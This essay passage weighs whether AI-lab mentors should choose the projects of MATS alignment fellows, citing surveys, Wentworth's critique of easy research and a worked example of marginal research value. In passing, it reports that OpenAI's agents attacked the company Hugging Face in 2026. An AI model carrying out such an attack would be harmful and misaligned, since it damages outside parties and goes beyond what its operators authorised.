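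Lab mentors may also know more about which problems arise in the most capable models. In a 2024 discussion of MATS fellows' career plans, Neel Nanda argued that some alignment research needs direct access to frontier models, though he admitted that he was biased as a Google DeepMind employee. Fellows usually don't get that access, but their mentors' experience can still help them. For example, a mentor who notices something odd in an unreleased model might ask a fellow to look for it in public ones.

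John Wentworth, whose 2022 MATS fellows spent a week choosing their question, would judge Tom's suggestion by a different test. In the discussion of his essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he asks whether a piece of work is general enough to stay relevant after researchers have solved the rest of the problem. Knowing how this year's model misbehaves helps a great deal with that model but may be a poor guide to what will matter in much more capable systems.

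Supervision is a more practical reason to let mentors choose the projects. Mary Phuong warns fellows that she would be less useful on a project they brought themselves, and 61% of the summer 2023 fellows said at least half of the value of MATS came from their mentor. MATS also concluded that mentors were especially valuable to fellows who published during the programme. But the other 39% got most of the value from other fellows, MATS staff and the researchers they met in Berkeley. A fellow with an unusual question would lose some of her mentor's help but could still get help from these other people.

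Finally, a lab may use the results. Nanda thinks it is extremely important to have a world-class alignment team at whichever organisation builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Fellows can help such a team directly by working on its problems, as the Anthropic fellow who developed a defence against jailbreaks did. But the more a company needs a result, the more likely it is to pay its own staff to produce it.

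### The case against

If the researchers who pitch projects share a mistaken assumption, many fellows will waste their time in the same way. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* gives an invented example of how a lab could end up with such an assumption. Sam runs a lab that is racing to build AGI and needs a safety strategy. He consults Eliezer, who thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, and Paul, whose views might barely allow it. Sam adopts Paul's view, or a version of it that is even more favorable to racing. If the lab then hires safety researchers who agree with Paul, they will sincerely pitch projects that fit his view.

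MATS tries to limit this risk by supporting many agendas. After a reader complained that a third of the summer 2023 projects were on evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth on mechanistic interpretability, MATS's Ryan Kidd replied that projects that often "touch reality" tend to offer the best value. He said MATS backed speculative agendas mainly for what it might learn from exploring them, and listed several it had supported that summer, including agent foundations and cooperation between AI systems. This range of agendas is a reasonable defence of MATS as a whole, but the defence doesn't apply to a programme in which one company's staff pitch all the projects.

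According to MATS, the median fellow shared a mentor with two other fellows in winter 2024-25, up from one in summer 2024. A mentor's judgement, good or bad, therefore affected more fellows.

Wentworth thinks alignment researchers choose tractable problems, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he lost them in the park. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who might both join MATS. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge the truth, and gets some small results. He keeps going and funders keep paying him, because they can see his results but can't easily measure whether he has made anyone safer.

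Nobody in the story assigns Alice or Bob a topic, so the field could drift towards easy problems even if every fellow chose freely. A lab mentor could speed up this drift by pitching only projects that will produce a paper in four months, or slow it by promising Alice support through a year without results.

AI researcher Leo Gao objected, in the discussion under *The Field of AI Alignment*, that people are bad at recognising progress in advance. Critics once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that would never lead to real understanding of language, and many researchers looked down on just making models bigger. Wentworth replied that the problem in alignment was that poor work attracted the most support, not that there was so much of it. He agreed that interpretability might be on track to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.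 Nanda's whole stream and some Anthropic mentors work on interpretability, so Wentworth's criticism applies to only part of what lab mentors supervise.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise a theory conference that Wentworth praises, called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly. He considers work on debate vitally important and thinks alarming demonstrations probably influence policy more than deeper science. A later reviewer of the essay argued that much of what Wentworth condemns is a sensible focus on problems people can solve, but agreed that labs have incentives to think alignment is easy.

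One mentor raised the same worry about MATS in late 2025, after walking round a poster session. The mentor said that most projects looked fairly shallow and that fellows' careers benefit most from work that others can easily assess, even when a mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. One of MATS's leaders acknowledged that more and more mentors care mainly about how well fellows carry out research, and less about whether they know AI safety strategy, but he considered this a strength.

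A company has commercial reasons to do some safety research, since a badly behaved model can lead to lawsuits or regulation. One writer argued in 2026 that companies will fund such research until another dollar spent on it brings in no more than a dollar spent on making models more capable. If outsiders then do some of it for free, they subsidize work the company would have done anyway. The company can spend less on safety, and society gains almost nothing. Published work could save money for every company that uses it.

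The objection is stronger against MATS than against Anthropic's own programme because Anthropic pays its fellows itself, while philanthropists pay for nearly everything at MATS, including fellows who carry out a lab researcher's idea. But mentoring also takes time from the labs' own research. When MATS surveyed its winter 2023-24 mentors, 95% said that supervising one more fellow would slow their own projects.

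The writer also made exceptions, since people who care about catastrophic risk may do the work better than whoever the company would otherwise have hired, and some research helps prevent catastrophes without helping the business much. Anthropic's Alignment Science team says it lacks the capacity to pursue many of the research directions it recommends, so at least some fellows probably work on problems the company would have left alone for a while.

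A lab researcher may hesitate to propose a project that could show that their employer should withdraw a product or stop building a model. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) concludes that corporate research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release and neglects the models' effects on users and society. The neglected areas include some that the companies themselves consider most dangerous, such as how persuasive models are.

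Anthropic's fellows have published awkward findings about Claude, and some have studied how AI affects people's skills. A gap in the published research doesn't prove that a company is reluctant to study a topic. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may keep some work private for good reasons, such as to avoid helping attackers.

In the 2024 discussion of fellows' career plans, MATS staff rejected the idea that lab mentors were unconcerned about the effects of their research. A critic agreed, but said lab researchers are badly placed to judge whether working at a lab does good, because their jobs depend on not believing that it is harmful. Tom can therefore care deeply about safety and still never think to propose a project on whether his employer should exist.

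### A worked example

The two sides can agree on most of the facts and still disagree about the conclusion, as an invented example shows. In this example, returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of researchers on a topic adds the same value. If *n* people already work on a topic of importance *I*, the total value is *I* × ln *n*, and one more researcher adds about *I* / *n*.

Suppose 200 researchers work on a lab topic with an importance of 10, and 20 work on a neglected topic with an importance of 3. Rosa would add 10 / 200 = 0.05 by working on the lab topic, or 3 / 20 = 0.15 by working on the neglected one. On this basis she should choose the neglected topic, even though it is less than a third as important.

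This leaves out whether someone else would have done the project and whether anyone will use the result. If *d* is the chance that the project would have happened anyway and *u* is the chance that someone uses it, Rosa's contribution becomes:

(*I* / *n*) × (1 − *d*) × *u*

Suppose the lab project has a 50% chance of happening anyway and a 60% chance of being useful to someone. Its value is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.015. Nobody else would do the neglected project, but it has only a 10% chance of being useful, so its value is also 0.15 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.015. The table shows how these values change when one input changes.

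| Change | Lab project | Neglected project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| The lab would never have done its project | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| The lab project had an 80% chance of happening anyway | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| The neglected result has a 20% chance of use | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| 40 people already work on the neglected topic | 0.015 | 0.0075 |

The two topics tie for one fellow but not for a whole cohort, because the value of adding another fellow falls faster on a smaller topic. With the original inputs, the best division of 22 fellows puts 20 on the lab topic and two on the neglected one. Each topic then grows by a tenth, and one more fellow would add the same to either. If the neglected result has a 20% chance of use instead of 10%, the best division puts 20 fellows on the neglected topic and two on the lab's. A ten-point change in a guess could therefore justify either the present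 arrangement or nearly its opposite.

All the inputs are uncertain. The best expert ratings of importance rest on a handful of answers. The yearly review's estimate for one research agenda ranges from 2 to 20 full-time researchers, and the value of an extra person would differ tenfold between the two ends of that range.

Labs know the most about *d*, since Tom can say whether his team had planned to do the project. The value of *d* may be rising. The writer who made the subsidy argument thinks companies have had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety since OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

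Even a project that would have happened anyway can have some value. If Rosa's work frees one of Tom's colleagues for another safety project that is half as valuable and would not otherwise have happened, the lab project's value rises from 0.015 to 0.0225. If the colleague moves to capabilities work instead, the freed time does not help safety and may harm it.

The chance that a result gets used, *u*, is the hardest to estimate, because it may take years to find out whether anyone used it. It also depends partly on who chose the project, because a result that no lab mentor supervised is less likely to reach the people at a lab who could apply it. If experts rated a topic's importance low because they expected nobody to act on the results, multiplying by *u* counts the same doubt twice.

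Logarithmic returns are an assumption, and they make nearly empty topics look extremely attractive. A researcher who joins one other person would add 3 × ln 2, or about 2.1, before the adjustments, which is more than 40 times what she would add to the lab topic. But two newcomers without a supervisor may achieve very little, and some topics need several people before anyone makes progress.

### What fellows would otherwise have done

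Without Tom's project, Rosa might have studied the same topic somewhere else, taken another mentor's topic, pursued her own question, or done no safety research. The project draws her away from a neglected question only if she would otherwise have worked on one, whether her own or another mentor's.

MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they would probably have done without the programme. It reported that the likely alternatives included working at a tech company and studying or doing research independently. Thirteen of the 60 fellows expected they would have done research with a mentor, but some of the options they mentioned were outside AI safety. In the next cohort, eight of the 63 fellows said they would have done alignment research with a mentor.

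These answers suggest that most fellows did not give up a place with another alignment mentor. Fellows who would have worked in tech did not displace any safety question by joining a stream. Fellows who would have done independent research are more likely to have set aside a neglected question, though some might have chosen a popular topic or given up without support. All 17 fellows who answered an optional question thought they would have spent the summer less usefully without MATS, and eight thought much less usefully. Fellows who liked the programme were probably more willing to answer.

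The survey question was about a world without MATS, which isn't quite the right comparison for a lab-led stream, because someone who turns down Tom's stream can often join another one. The figures are also old, and newcomers now have more alternatives. SPAR, a remote programme that people can join part-time, accepted about 300 applicants in one recent round, roughly three times as many as MATS.

In the summer 2023 survey, about a quarter of fellows reported "total creative control" over their research direction, another quarter picked from a list or received an assigned project, and the rest were somewhere in between. These figures are only a rough measure of who chose the questions, because MATS doesn't separate lab mentors from others, or listed projects from assigned ones. A fellow might also report total control after joining a stream with a narrow agenda. Still, the figures suggest that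 a sizeable minority could have worked on their own question at the time without leaving MATS.

If Rosa turns down Tom's project to study a neglected question, he can probably find someone nearly as good to replace her. MATS accepted 4.3% of applicants in summer 2025, and it described the people it narrowly rejected from an earlier cohort as generally quite talented. So her choice would add a researcher to the neglected question, provided she can find money and supervision, without setting the lab's topic back much. Displacement is therefore a bigger concern for the few fellows with a promising question of their own than for the typical fellow.

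The effect may last beyond the fellowship. MATS expects to achieve more through fellows' later careers than through the research they do in the programme, and Nanda has found that fellows often want to stay in the field they worked in at MATS. But fellows with lab mentors don't necessarily go on to work at labs. Marius Hobbhahn, whom MATS lists as a former fellow of Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, became chief executive of Apollo Research, a separate alignment organisation in London.

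### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy for MATS would be to accept more mentors from outside the labs. It could do little of this in 2023, when it had turned down only about two people who offered to mentor. For winter 2026 it accepted 27% of mentor applicants, so it now has many more people to choose from. It has already chosen among middling applicants in a way that makes the research more varied. But if the extra mentors study the same problems as lab staff, as Redwood's mentors mostly do, adding them will bring few new questions.

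Reserving some places for fellows' own proposals would address the problem more directly. MATS's earlier own-proposal route was similar, and its new Residency gives experienced researchers comparable freedom. In the worked example, two places in 22 would be enough, or about 11 in a cohort of 120. The real number could be much higher or lower, but a programme can try a few such places while keeping the benefits of mentor choice for everyone else.

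These fellows would still need an adviser. The mentor who found the posters shallow tried a version of this in 2025 by choosing fellows who would be happy to think for the whole programme without feeling pressure to produce something others could assess. There seems to be some demand for such places. One applicant to MATS, who was new to AI and had no coding skills, wanted to think and write about intelligence but had great difficulty finding a mentor who would allow it. Most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis.

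Governments and philanthropists could also fund the topics that labs leave out, as Delaney and Guest recommend in *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*. This might be fairly easy to arrange at MATS, because two philanthropic funders provide almost all of its money. Kidd said in 2023 that funders' preferences partly determined which mentors MATS supported, and that he was looking for other funders so that MATS could make more speculative bets. A funder could, for example, offer to pay for ten extra places in multi-agent safety if MATS found good mentors for them.

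If good work on a hard problem shows no results for years, funders can't easily distinguish it from bad work, so it is difficult to know whom to fund. One reader of Wentworth's essay raised this difficulty but had no solution. MATS partly addresses it by giving extra weight to specialists' ratings when it chooses mentors in neglected areas. Specialists can at least tell whether someone understands the research problem, though they may be too generous to their own field.

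Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, and to let them form a community mostly separate from today's alignment researchers. He thinks they are more likely to see how to approach the hard problems. Other researchers doubted that a physicist's training was the main thing missing, and one suggested that willingness to stay confused for a long time mattered more. A separate community would have fewer contacts at the labs, so people there would be less likely to use its results.

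One physics PhD student who read the essay was interested in alignment but had no research ideas yet, and thought that working on the problem with someone might produce some. The student's only plan was to look for something interesting at MATS and apply, which seemed likely to lead to the kind of easy research Wentworth criticises. A reserved place would help such a student only if it came with a mentor willing to work on a hard problem without a ready-made project.

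In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to learn how to prepare candidates better for jobs in AI safety. It could use similar interviews to ask which important questions nobody is hiring people to study, and then look for mentors who would supervise work on those questions.
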